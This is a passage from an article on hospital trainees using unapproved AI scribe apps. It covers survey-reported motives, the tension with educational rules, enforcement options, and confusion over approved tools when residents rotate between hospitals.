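Of these methods, only giving trainees an approved tool addresses the reasons people give for using unapproved ones. Speed and better functionality together account for 69% of providers' main reasons in the Wolters Kluwer survey, and a good approved scribe could offer both. It would do less for the 26% who cited curiosity, though a hospital could let them try new tools on invented patients. These stated reasons do not prove that people would give up an unapproved app once they had an approved one, and they could return to it if the approved tool worked badly.

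This method also conflicts with the educational reasons for making trainees wait. A first-year resident at Queen's may watch a preceptor finish a note in two minutes with a scribe, then have to write the next one unaided. The bus driver's resident was in much the same position. A program that withholds scribes should expect some trainees to be tempted to use one anyway. It can reduce that temptation by explaining the reason for the wait, cutting the number of notes beginners must write, or allowing dictation from the start, as Western does.

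A sensible approach for most hospitals is to first offer a usable approved tool and make it safe to admit mistakes, then reserve discipline for people who conceal unapproved use or continue it after a warning. Blocking sites on hospital computers is a reasonable addition, but it does not cover phones.

### Rules that change with each rotation

Trainees have a harder time following these rules than permanent staff because trainees rotate between hospitals. An OHSU resident working elsewhere has to follow both their own program's rules and the host hospital's, and the host's rules differ from one rotation to the next.

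The boundary between sites can be unclear. OHSU defines its facilities as those on its information network. A clinic staffed by OHSU doctors could be on another network and so have a different list of approved tools.

A resident who moves between hospitals can use an unapproved tool out of habit. For example, a hospital might approve an AI scribe and put it on a resident's phone for an October rotation. In November the resident moves to a hospital that uses a different product, but the first app is still on the phone and logged in, and the resident knows how it works. Using it at the second hospital would be unapproved, even though the resident had permission to use it a week earlier at the first. The first hospital's agreement with the company would not normally cover the second hospital's patients, and the recording would end up in the first hospital's account.

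Annual training is poorly suited to this problem. Each site would do better to give arriving trainees a one-page list of the tools they may use, the permitted uses and whom to ask about anything else. The hospital they are leaving could remove their access to its AI scribe when it collects their badges on the last day.
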